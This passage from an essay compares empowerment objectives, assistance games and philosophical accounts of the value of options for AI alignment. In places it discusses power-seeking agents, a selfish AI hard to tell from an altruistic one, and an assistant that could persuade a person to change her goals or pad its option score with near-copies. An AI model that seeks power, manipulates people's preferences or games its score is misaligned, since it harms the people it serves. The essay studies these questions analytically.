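The hall example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose an agent is told to go to A, B, C or D, each equally likely, and a fixed decoder infers the command from the exit the agent took, giving that exit a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. If the agent always obeys, the true information is 2 bits and the bound is 1.96. Now suppose it always takes the next exit along, going to B when told A, to C when told B, and so on. The exit still identifies the command, so the true information is still 2 bits, but the bound falls to -4.64. A decoder that could learn the shift would bring the bound back to 2 bits, although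 the agent would never reach its commanded goal. Mutual information requires only that different commands have different results, even if those results are not the right ones for achieving the goals.

The bound means that a good average score at reaching goals guarantees some control over outcomes, but an agent can have that control without obeying commands. The bounded quantity also differs slightly from empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, because the designer fixes the distribution of commands instead of choosing the one that carries the most information. Unlike this bound, the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* goes from effective empowerment to average reward.

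A decoder can also be partly fixed and partly learned, and the learned part shifts the agent's goals towards what it is able to do. Choi and colleagues let the decoder learn a separate spread for each dimension of the goal. They tested it on a simulated point that moved freely in one direction and was pushed by random forces in the other. The learned spread was 0.37 in the first direction and 1.65 in the second, so the agent's reward depended mostly on the part of the goal it could control. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in the undisturbed dimension faster than an agent with a fixed spread.

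When the decoder is a neural network, it can get better at recognising an agent's skills while the agent gets worse at reaching goals it is given. Choi and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid 1,000 skills using a training trick adapted from goal-reaching, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever the agent did achieve. The trick raised the decoder's accuracy at recognising the skills from 10% to 76%. But when the humanoid was given target movements taken from expert policies, its average squared error in speed rose from 0.33 to 1.57. With 10 or 20 skills, the trick improved both measures. The link between the two fields is useful for sharing methods, but making behaviour more distinguishable did not reliably improve control over goals that someone else had chosen.

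### Universal AI

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a bolder claim, that an ideal reward-maximiser also maximises empowerment. Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Hayashi and Takahashi have it choose the action that maximises

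$$Q(h,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $Q$ is the estimated return, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\zeta$ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. Their abstract describes the second term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the original version has $\lambda = 0$, which removes it.

They then split a variational form of empowerment over the next $k$ steps into two parts:

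$$\mathcal{E} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\right] + I(z;h)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\zeta$ is from the optimal policy and is 0 when the two agree. $I(z;h)$ is the mutual information between the agent's action sequence $z$ and the resulting history. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the negative divergence with the penalty in the agent's objective. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to 0 and $\mathcal{E}$ rises. In this sense, universal AI "maximizes" variational empowerment.

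Having options is achieving goals on average only in a much weaker sense than the title suggests. The part of $\mathcal{E}$ that grows measures how well the agent has learned the optimal policy, while the part about influence, $I(z;h)$, does not depend on $\zeta$. $I(z;h)$ is first defined as a maximum over ways of acting, which would make it ordinary empowerment, but the derivation then sets the way of acting to the optimal policy. If the agent's goal is A, which is a dead end, the optimal policy always goes to A. The agent's actions under that policy never vary, so the mutual information is 0, yet $\mathcal{E}$ is highest when the agent has learned to go straight to A.

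Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent could seek power out of an intrinsic drive for control as well as for reward. That may be true of an agent designed to have such a drive, but the equation does not show that a reward-maximiser has one. The paper reports no experiments, and its convergence result assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and already gives the true environment some probability.

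### Distant horizons

The results so far depend on a goal prior. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that the prior hardly matters when the goals are far enough in the future. He asks readers what they would like to become in a thousand or a million subjective years. Few could answer in detail, but he expects nearly everyone to want health, wealth, knowledge and influence, at least as options. An AI could then empower people to pursue their own values without needing an accurate model of those values.

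Cannell argues from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but humans reproduce about 32 years after birth, or some $10^{11}$ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, and no brain could plan every action that far ahead. In Cannell's account, evolution instead gave humans drives such as curiosity and the pursuit of status, which promote empowerment and, through it, reproduction. He applies the same reasoning to plans in general. He argues that as the planning horizon lengthens, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals converge on what he calls a "golden path", which empowerment estimates directly.

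An example shows why patience could have this effect. Suppose a person can spend ten steps fetching a key before she settles in a permanent outcome. She gets nothing during those steps, but the key would let her reach an outcome worth 0.9 a step to her. If her best outcome without the key is worth 0.5 a step, fetching it is worthwhile when $\gamma^{10} \times 0.9 > 0.5$, which requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.94. If she can already get 0.8, $\gamma$ must be above about 0.99. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, any improvement justifies any fixed delay, so people with very different goals all fetch the key unless they can already reach their best outcome without it.

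To get from this to AI safety, Cannell claims that at least one of four statements must be true:

- In realistic environments, goals do not converge on empowerment.
- A drive for approximate empowerment is not useful for building general AI.
- General AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

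He finds the first three implausible and accepts the fourth. He adds that most technical objections to an AI that empowers people would apply equally to one that empowers itself. He also accepts the awkward consequence that the two would behave alike for a long time, because an altruistic AI needs power too, and that people might not be able to tell them apart by what they say and do.

Cannell expects the argument to survive Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it, because he thinks empowerment is by construction the proxy on which plans for different goals converge. As evidence he cites experiments in which empowered agents behaved sensibly, including one by Franzmeyer and colleagues with an assistant that did not know its leader's goal. The assistant opened a door for the leader and then got out of the way when it had a long planning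 horizon. With a short horizon, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel that offered few choices but led to the reward.

That experiment fits the claim about horizons, but a small grid world is weak evidence about plans that span centuries. The argument is also strongest for the early part of a plan, when everyone is still gathering means. Commenters on the essay objected that such an AI would want people to gather resources and never spend them. Cannell concedes that sex and reproduction do not reduce to empowerment, but replies that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change. Even if that is right, a prediction about what people will come to want gives someone who has those values now little reason to discount them.

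### One known goal

Cannell's view implies that agents with different goals act alike for a while, but the formal results do not establish this. POWER equals average goal achievement by definition, whichever prior one chooses. Kreps's formula holds for some collection of tastes, and Choi and colleagues' bound holds for a chosen distribution of commands. An agent with one known goal can act quite differently from an agent that pursues the average over many goals.

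Turner and colleagues prove theorems about when most reward functions favour keeping options open, but they also give an example in which most favour the action that leaves fewer options. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state offers every lasting outcome that the second does and one more. However, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most reward functions.

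Maximising POWER can differ from achieving the goal even when the goal is certain. Suppose the prior puts all its weight on a reward of 1 at A and 0 everywhere else. The hall then has a POWER of 1, because A is one step away, and A also has a POWER of 1. An agent rewarded with its POWER at every step does equally well by going to A or staying in the hall for ever. If the prior gives B even a 1% chance of being the goal instead, A's POWER drops to 0.99 while the hall's remains 1, so the agent stays in the hall.

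## The view that only achieved ends have value

If only achieved ends have value, an agent that waits in the hall forever never gains anything from its position. On this view, an option can be worth keeping, but all of its worth comes from the chance that somebody will take it.

### Capacity and activity

The philosophical case goes back to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Aristotle distinguishes capacity (*dunamis*, also translated as potency) from activity (*energeia*, or actuality), and explains the difference mostly by examples. Someone who is building differs from someone who is able to build in the way that someone awake differs from someone asleep, or that someone who is seeing differs from someone who has sight but has their eyes shut.

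Aristotle accepts that unused capacities exist. The Megarians, a rival school, held that a thing can act only while it is acting. Aristotle replies that a builder would then lose his art whenever he stopped work, with no explanation of how he got it back when he started again. People would also go blind many times a day. So the exits that a person never uses are real options, and the only dispute is about their value.

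In the eighth chapter of Book Theta, he argues that activity is prior to capacity, which *Metaphysics* scholarship treats as a central claim: *The Aim and the Argument of Aristotle's Metaphysics* calls it the main conclusion of the book. He means this in several senses:

- **Definition.** To say what a capacity is, one has to say what it is a capacity to do.
- **Time.** A particular seed exists before the plant that grows from it, but an earlier plant produced the seed. People also learn to play the harp by playing it.
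- **Substance.** Whatever comes to be moves towards an end, and the activity is the end for which the capacity exists. Animals have sight in order to see, and do not see in order to have sight.

Only the claim about ends bears much on value. Someone who values options for their own sake can agree that every option is an option to do something, and that somebody must have done such things before. Aristotle also allows an exception to the claim about ends, since learners exercise a skill in order to acquire it. But they want the skill so that they can use it later, so its use is still the end.

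Even the claim about ends doesn't seem to show that an unused capacity has no value. It may explain why animals have eyes, but people can value a thing for reasons other than the one that explains why it exists. Aristotle comes closer to supporting the view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks whether the chief good lies in possessing something or in using it. He points out that a sleeper can have a good state of mind that produces no good result, and that Olympic crowns go to winners among those who compete, not to the strongest or most beautiful people present. He also says that happiness is not a potentiality, and that nobody would call a virtuous person happy if they spent their whole life inactive.

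In the same book, Aristotle treats options as means. He thinks that friends, riches and political power are instruments for acting well, and that noble action is difficult or impossible without some such resources. He describes wealth as useful only for the sake of something else.

Aristotle's Olympic remark fits some goal-achieving objectives better than others. If the only goal is to win, a runner who competes well and loses scores nothing. Aristotle defines the human good as activity in accordance with virtue, so an objective based on his view would have to count acting well among the outcomes it scores.

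### Seeing and building

For some capacities, the end is the exercise itself. Sight produces nothing besides seeing, whereas building also produces a house. A passage in the sixth chapter of Book Theta gives a test: someone who is seeing something has already seen it, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it, because the end comes only when the work is finished. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, argues that Aristotle wrote this passage but that it does not belong in the *Metaphysics*, while *Being as Activity* defends its place there. The eighth chapter uses seeing and building to draw much the same distinction, so the dispute hardly matters here.

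The distinction does matter for an objective that counts options. Suppose a visitor to a gallery can look at any of five paintings, and looking at one leaves her able to look at any of the five later. The count stays at five whether she looks or keeps her eyes shut, so it gives an agent no reason to help her look or to stop her.

Suppose she has a pile of timber that would make a house, a boat or a barn. Building the house reduces the possible products from three to one. An agent that earns a point per step for each product still possible will try to leave the timber alone. The exits in the hall are like the timber. Her skill as a builder is different, because she keeps it after the house is finished and may improve it by building. Counting options and achieving goals therefore conflict most when reaching one end uses up something that could have served another. In such cases, according to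 the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the product is better than the activity that makes it, so an agent that guards the timber gives up the more valuable of the two.

A simple count of options also includes outcomes that a capacity is not for. Aristotle notes that the art of medicine can produce disease as well as health, but says that it concerns health in its own right and disease only incidentally. A count treats the two as equal options for the doctor, but if medicine is for the sake of health, her ability to cause disease adds nothing to medicine's worth.

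### A menu is worth its best item

Economists have a version of the view that requires no theory of what capacities are for. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard way to assess a menu: assume that the person will later choose the best item on it. If $u(a)$ is how much she likes item $a$, then menu $A$ is at least as good for her as menu $B$ exactly when

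$$\max_{a \in A} u(a) \;\ge\; \max_{b \in B} u(b)$$

Suppose she gives fish a value of 3, steak 2 and soup 1. A menu of fish alone is worth 3, and so is a menu of all three, but adding fish to a menu of steak and soup raises its worth from 2 to 3.

One can also state the rule as a condition on menus, without mentioning how much she likes each dish:

$$\text{if } A \succsim B, \text{ then } A \sim A \cup B$$

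In words, if one menu is at least as good as another, then the two combined are exactly as good as the better one. This condition captures the rule for anyone who can compare any two menus consistently. Any menu can be built by starting with one dish and adding the others one by one. At each step, the condition makes the enlarged menu exactly as good as the better of the old menu and the new dish on its own, so the finished menu is exactly as good as its best single dish. Kreps's axioms, by contrast, allow people to break this condition.

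By this rule, a person in the hall who wants A loses nothing if a bricklayer closes B, C and D, but loses a great deal if he closes only A, even though that removes fewer options.

If she likes A and B equally and better than the rest, she loses nothing when the assistant closes one of them, but she does lose something when it closes both. An assistant that judged each exit separately could find both dispensable and close both. To avoid this, it would have to work out the values again after every closure.

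The rule also assumes she knows her tastes and will choose well. If she is unsure what she will want, one has to average over her possible tastes, as in POWER. People who think only achieved ends have value can accept that average as a guide, but only until the goal is known.

### Lives and opportunities

Welfarists make a similar claim in ethics. They hold that what matters about a situation is how well people's lives go in it, so opportunities matter only through the lives they lead to. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, defended a version of this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), arguing that talents and dispositions are valuable only because of the conscious life in which people exercise them, or which their exercise promotes. He understood a disposition as a tendency to act or feel in a certain way in certain conditions, and saw nothing to value in it apart from those acts and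 feelings and their effects. Similarly, an exit to B is a fact about what would happen if she walked that way. If she never does, and the exit affects her in no other way, it makes no life better.

Amartya Sen's reply, probably the strongest, is that two people can end up in the same condition although only one of them could have done otherwise, and that this difference matters in itself. A welfarist can answer that choosing is part of a life, so a person who picks A from four exits has done something that a person with one exit has not. But nobody can choose A from four exits unless the other three are there, so a welfarist who gives this answer must accept that some unused options count, though only those the person knows about. The welfarist could still say that bricking up an exit the person had never noticed did them no harm.

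A different objection concerns rights. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains that many moral theories give individuals claims that limit what others may do to them, even for a greater total benefit. On such a theory, the bricklayer might wrong her without making her life worse. That would be a serious objection to welfarism as a complete theory of right action, but it doesn't show that the unused exits had any value.

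Gabriel also suggests that reinforcement learning may be easier to align with theories like utilitarianism, because both involve maximising some good over time. This similarity does not show whether that good should be achieved ends or options, since either can serve as a reward.

### Assistance games

If only achieved ends matter, an assistant should help a person achieve her ends, but it may not know what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model of this situation that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same Markov decision process and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the person wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a goal prior that both know, and only the person sees its value. At each step both observe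 the state, choose an action and see what the other did.

The robot always tries to maximise the person's reward, and it learns about $\theta$, the parameters of that reward, because this helps it do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that copies human goals. After watching people want coffee in the morning, such a robot might come to want coffee for itself, which nobody needs it to do.

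This objective does not reward options, but the robot can still have reason to keep them. In an example from the same paper, $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$ to a person, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that the prior over $\theta$ is uniform, and that she makes two staples if $\theta$ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise.

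To find the value of waiting, suppose also that the robot could learn $\theta$ exactly before setting its machines. The values below exclude the two items she makes herself.

| What the robot has seen | Its belief about $\theta$ | Best output now | Expected value now | Expected value if it first learned $\theta$ | Gain from learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 67.8 | 17.8 |
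| One of each | Uniform from 1/3 to 2/3 | 50 of each | 50 | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| Two staples | Uniform from 0 to 1/3 | 90 staples | 75 | 75 | 0 |

Before it has seen anything, the robot would give up as much as 17.8 units of reward to keep all three outputs possible until it knew more. After she makes two staples, it would give up nothing, because 90 staples is the best output for every value of $\theta$ that is still possible. The robot could then scrap its paperclip machine without expecting any loss, even though it still doesn't know $\theta$.

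The robot therefore has reason to keep its options open when it might learn something that would change its action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will receive no further information should act as if $\theta$ were equal to its average under the robot's current belief. Such a robot has no use for options, even if it is very uncertain about $\theta$. On average, new evidence lowers the gain from learning more, but one surprising observation can raise it.

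Delay also lowers the value of achieving a goal. Suppose a robot must carry someone to A or B, and can find out which she wants by waiting one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting guarantees success but reduces its value to 0.9. The robot should therefore go at once if it is 99% sure of A, but wait if it is only 80% sure. The agent rewarded with POWER, by contrast, stayed in the hall even when the chance of B was only 1%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related kind of caution, in which a robot typically chooses not to act after seeing human actions that reduce its confidence.

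The robot with the keys to the hall would behave in the same way. Suppose her success is worth 1 and each exit kept open subtracts 0.05 from that value. While A, B, C and D are equally likely to be her goal, each open exit adds 0.25 to her chance of success, so the robot keeps them all open. Once she sets off towards A, the robot might give A a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. It would then close B, C and D, because this avoids subtracting 0.15 and lowers her chance of success by only 0.03. If only achieved ends have value, the robot has done nothing wrong.

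### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

Closing those exits depends on how well the robot has understood her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks to A may want only A, may slightly prefer A to B, or may be taking the nearest exit.

The robot need not tell two goals apart if they call for the same action, as with the 90 staples, but only while it faces the same choice. If A later becomes blocked, the robot needs to know how she ranks the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator showed a robot how to move around a grid, and the robot then started from a random cell. A demonstrator who went straight to the best area and stayed there taught the robot where that area was, but little about the rest of the grid.

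The assistance game gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more than paperclips. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and one of each only 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. In the best joint strategy, though, the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. To choose this way, she has to work out what the robot will believe, which is possible when both know the prior.

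Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations designed to inform the robot led to better results on all their measures than demonstrations that maximised reward. The teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well ordinary people would teach.

A robot also can't identify a goal that its prior leaves out. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier experiments allowed for about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* used about $10^{400}$ to come closer to the range of goals that people bring to an assistant. A larger set makes it less likely that the true goal is missing, but gives the robot more goals to tell apart.

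When a robot assists several people, some may have a reason to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a case in which people with different preferences first choose among several alternatives, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone might exaggerate a preference to influence the robot in her favour, but to do so she has to choose an alternative that is worse for her in the meantime. They examined how far this loss deters her.

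Teaching also doesn't help someone who doesn't know what she wants, because the model assumes that the person knows $\theta$. Gabriel argues that people may also be mistaken about what they ought to value, so studying their choices cannot by itself settle what an AI should promote. A defender of the view can reply that this is a problem about which ends are good, and gives no reason to value options nobody will use. That seems right, but an assistant with no reliable way to find the good ends has more reason to keep its mistakes reversible.

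Changing goals are harder for the original model to handle because it fixes $\theta$ for the whole game. If the robot has closed B and she later comes to want it, the robot learns this from her change of direction too late to keep B open. A designer could instead let the goal change over time and have the robot estimate the chance that she will want each exit now or later. At the cost used above, B is then worth keeping open whenever that chance exceeds 0.05. Such a robot might keep many exits open for years, purely because of the ends they could serve.

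The designer would then have to model how people's goals change and decide whether a goal the person will drop tomorrow counts as much as the one that replaces it. If the robot's reward depends on what she wants at the time, the robot also has a reason to influence her goals. It could increase its reward by persuading her to prefer the exit that is easiest to keep open.

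## The view that options have value whether or not they are used

The robot with the keys closed B, C and D once it was nearly sure the person wanted A. If it was right, she ended up where she would have gone anyway. Amartya Sen gave the best-known reasons for thinking she was still worse off.

### Functioning and capability

Sen uses "functioning" to mean something a person does or is, such as being well fed, reading or taking part in politics. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he defines capability as the opportunity to achieve valuable combinations of functionings. The combinations matter because a woman may be able to have children or a job but not both, and a list of separate abilities would not show this. Her capability set therefore consists of whole ways of living, of which she can have only one.

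Sen's standard case compares two people who go without food. One is fasting, like Gandhi, and could eat at any time, while the other has nothing to eat. They may be equally undernourished, so anyone who looks only at functionings such as nourishment must count them as equally deprived. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* makes the same comparison with poets who starve in garrets. All of them are in poor health, but those who chose this life have attained their capabilities as free people, while those whom society forced into it have not.

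The two hungry people also differ in ways that have little to do with options. The one who is starving is probably afraid and doesn't know when the hunger will end, whereas the one who is fasting has a purpose. A better test compares two girls who both want to become doctors and do. One girl's parents would have allowed nothing else, but she never finds this out because she never wants anything else. Many people would still say that the other girl had something she lacked, though probably with less confidence than in the fasting case.

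### Agency and well-being, freedom and achievement

Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, looks at people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and argues that neither includes the other. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, shows how this distinction crosses a second one, between achievement and freedom:

| | Agency | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Success in the goals a person has chosen and has reason to pursue | How good her life is, judged by her functionings |
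| Freedom | Her freedom to choose such goals and bring them about | Her freedom to achieve what makes up her well-being, which is her capability |

A person's agency goals, such as protecting the environment or ruining her enemies, need not be good for her. An assistant told to preserve her options would have to determine whether that meant options for pursuing her goals or options for her well-being, because a hunger strike is an option of the first kind that may do her well-being a lot of harm.

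Sen also separates control from what he calls effective freedom. A person has control if she makes the decisions herself. She has effective freedom if other people decide as she would choose, and do so because she would choose it. Keleher points out that more control is not always better. People who post letters, for example, would gain nothing from having to decide which van collects each one.

Keleher illustrates effective freedom with a cake. Alex wants chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one. If Bailey does it because Alex wants it, Alex's effective freedom has increased. If Bailey meant to bake something else and used the wrong mix, Alex gets the cake without gaining any effective freedom. Sen would still count the second case as a success for Alex's agency. Keleher argues that this is a mistake, because the event doesn't reflect any power of Alex's. The same test would apply to a robot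 that carries someone to A. The robot adds to her effective freedom if it goes there because she wants A, but not if it was only going there to recharge.

Any count of reachable outcomes leaves out both the robot's reason and what Sen calls the process side of freedom. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he notes that sentencing someone without a proper trial can violate their rights whatever verdict a fair trial would have reached. Capability covers only the opportunity side of freedom, so even a perfect measure of options would miss the process side.

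### Capability as a political aim

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum based a theory of justice on capabilities. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities that everyone is entitled to: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a government should aim to give adults these capabilities and let them choose their own functionings. People disagree about how to live, and a government that pushed them into particular functionings would be deciding for them. For example, a person may choose to fast despite having plenty of food, or to work despite having time for play. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who may have to go to school now to have capabilities later.

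This is a strong reason for a government, or an AI assistant with similar reach, to provide options and let people choose among them, but a weaker reason to think that unused options have value. Someone who holds that only achieved ends count could support the same policy, on the grounds that officials are bad at choosing ends for other people or that coercion spoils those ends. Nussbaum goes further, because she regards choosing as part of a life with dignity.

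Sen has declined to give a fixed list of capabilities. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, explains that he thinks theory alone cannot produce one, and that the people a policy affects should decide through public discussion which capabilities matter. She adds that different uses need different lists, so a study of poverty and a theory of justice may use different ones. Designers of empowerment objectives face a similar problem when they choose which variables to measure empowerment over, and they usually decide without consulting anyone else.

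### Describing an act by the alternatives refused

Sen noticed that the description of a functioning can include the difference between fasting and starving. Fasting means going without food when one could have eaten. He calls this a refined functioning and describes it as choosing $x$ from a set $S$. A person who leaves the open hall by the first exit achieves "A, chosen from A, B, C and D". If a bricklayer has closed the other exits, the same person achieves only "A, chosen from A".

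With outcomes described in this way, an objective that scores only achieved outcomes can reward options. It also avoids the endless waiting that results from rewarding open exits at every step. Suppose the robot receives a single score when she leaves, equal to 1 for reaching A plus 0.1 for each other exit that is open. With all four exits open, leaving at once is worth 1.3, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ leaving one step later is worth only 1.17. A robot with this objective leaves the exits open and lets her go. It would delay her by a step if it could open two more exits in that time, because $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ is more than 1.3, but it has no reason to keep her in the hall indefinitely.

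Options count as achievements here only because the description of the outcome now mentions them. Anyone who thinks unused options have value can score "A, chosen from four" above "A, chosen from one", and anyone who disagrees can give both the same score. The claim that only achieved ends have value therefore rules out neither view, and the two sides still disagree about whether the unused options make the outcome better.

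The restatement makes the view more precise, because anyone who uses it must decide whether $S$ includes exits the person never noticed. Whatever they decide, options she never chose from, perhaps because she died before leaving the hall, add nothing to the score. Someone who thinks those options were also worth having cannot accept the restatement as complete.

### Three accounts of capacity

Philosophers of freedom and power have drawn similar distinctions. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor contrasts freedom as an opportunity, which consists in what a person could do whether or not she does it, with freedom as an exercise, which she has only to the extent that she directs her own life. Taylor argues that a pure opportunity concept overlooks obstacles inside a person. For example, a woman in a hall with four open exits may still not be free in any sense she cares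 about if she is too frightened to leave.

Effective empowerment depends on what a person does, but it is a poor measure of exercise because it measures variation in behaviour, and self-direction often produces very little variation. Someone who picks an exit by rolling a die has an effective empowerment of 2 bits, while someone who has thought hard about her life and walks straight to A has 0.

Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), treats power as a kind of ability and warns against two mistakes. The "exercise fallacy" equates a power with its use, so that nobody has a power until they are seen using it. The "vehicle fallacy" equates a power with whatever provides it, such as money or weapons. A designer who rewarded an assistant for the size of someone's bank balance would commit the vehicle fallacy, since the money may buy nothing that person can use. Morriss also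 distinguishes ability from "ableness", which is what a person can do in their actual circumstances. Someone who is starving has the ability to eat but, without food, lacks the ableness. Reachable states in a Markov decision process are closer to ableness, because they depend on actual circumstances, such as which doors are locked. These distinctions show that an unused power is still a power but, like Aristotle's reply to the Megarians, they don't show that it has value.

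In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argues that freedom has what he calls non-specific value, which does not depend on the worth of any particular thing one is free to do. If all the value of the exit to B came from B, one could list what each exit is worth and never mention freedom. Carter argues that such a list would leave out this additional value. For example, someone might reasonably pay for a fifth exit without knowing where it led.

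Non-specific value can still be instrumental. If nobody can foresee which freedoms will lead to useful discoveries, there is a reason to protect freedoms in general, but the reason is still that they may prove useful, as it is when options are valued by averaging over unknown goals. The third view needs a reason that would remain if everyone's goals were known. Robert Nozick offered one when he wrote that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to an overall plan. John Stuart Mill's argument that choosing develops a person's faculties is different, because it makes options a means to that development. It also favours some options over others, since choosing between a good apple and a rotten one gives little practice in choosing.

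### A theorem about counting

If options count whatever they contain, the obvious measure is their number. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative. The axioms concern menus drawn from a finite set, ranked by how much freedom of choice they give:

- Any two menus with a single item give the same freedom, because neither gives any choice.
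- A menu with two items gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus never changes which of them gives more freedom.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by how many items they have. The first axiom ranks {A} equally with {C}, and the third keeps them equal when B is added to both, so {A, B} ranks equally with {B, C}. The first axiom also ranks {B} equally with {D}, and adding C to both shows that {B, C} ranks equally with {C, D}. So {A, B} and {C, D} rank equally, and the same steps work for any two menus of the same size. A longer menu ranks above a shorter one because the second axiom ranks {A, B} above {A}, and the third preserves that order when the same items are added to both.

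The rule that a menu is worth its best item breaks the first two axioms. It ranks fish alone above soup alone, and it gives a menu of fish and soup no more value than a menu of fish alone.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's count. It satisfies all three axioms because one reachable state gives 0 bits whichever state it is, a second raises this to 1 bit, and adding a new state to two positions leaves their order unchanged. Klyubin and colleagues started from information theory and Pattanaik and Xu from a theory of freedom, but they reached the same ranking, so objections to the count apply to both.

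Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Sen objected to the first axiom with the example of a man who likes to walk home from the office. Sen thought it absurd to say that this man is equally free whether he is allowed only to walk or only to hop on one leg. The second axiom has a similar problem, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. Taylor had made a related point about countries. Communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights, so it may come out freer than Britain if one simply counts the acts that each country's rules prevent.

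### Two cars and a train

The third axiom faces a different objection. In *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, Bervoets and Gravel (2006) describe someone who has to make a journey. Having to go in a blue car may involve as much freedom as having to go by train. If so, the axiom implies that adding a red car to both menus keeps them equal, so a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a red car. Bervoets and Gravel quote a remark by Thomas Aquinas with the same structure: an angel is worth more than a stone, but two angels need not be worth more than an angel and a stone.

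This puzzle matters in practice for AI agents because near-copies are often the easiest options to make. A robot that earns a point for each exit open to a person could brick up B, C and D and open ten doors to slightly different versions of A. Its score would rise from 4 to 11, even though people who wanted B could no longer reach it and people who wanted A would gain almost nothing.

Empowerment partly avoids this problem, because it counts only outcomes that the agent's sensor can tell apart. If the sensor cannot detect colour, the red and blue cars count as one option. If it mistakes one colour for the other one time in ten, the choice between the cars is worth about 0.53 bits, equivalent to 1.44 distinct options. A camera that always told the colours apart would raise this to one bit. But empowerment depends here on how easily the sensor confuses the two colours, which may have little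 to do with how much the difference matters to anyone.

### Repairs by quality

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, answers an objection like Sen's by giving each option $x$ a positive weight $\alpha(x)$ and ranking menus by their total weight. If one option combines good nutrition with basic liberties and another involves starvation and severe restrictions, the second can have a weight close to 0. This approach gives up the first axiom and keeps the other two.

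Without the first axiom, the ranking depends on the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that the rankings produced by different weights agree only where one menu contains everything in another and more. The designer therefore has to choose the weights, and weights that sum to 1 have the same form as a goal prior. In the hall, the sum of the prior probabilities of the exits in reach is the chance that the goal is among them. The weights may represent something else, such as a judgement about human rights, but an agent that maximises their total will rank positions as if it were averaging over goals.

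Weighting the options also doesn't account for similarity between them, so ten near-copies of a good option still count as ten good options. Because weighting keeps the third axiom, adding a train to a menu with a red car adds more value than adding a blue car only if the train is worth more by itself.

A different repair counts only significant options, which Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating Choice*, define as those that a reasonable person in the chooser's position could prefer to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option should then increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should make no difference. However, they prove that these two rules conflict with Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking home to hopping. Adding walking to a menu with only hopping then increases freedom. By the first axiom, having only hopping gives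 as much freedom as having only walking, so having both also gives more freedom than having only walking. But hopping is insignificant beside walking, so adding it to a menu with only walking should make no difference.

Counting only sensible options therefore means accepting that some menus with one item give more freedom than others. It also requires deciding who is reasonable, and a person with unusual tastes may find that the option she most wants does not count. The rule does not always remove near-copies either, since reasonable people prefer different colours of car.

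### Repairs by diversity

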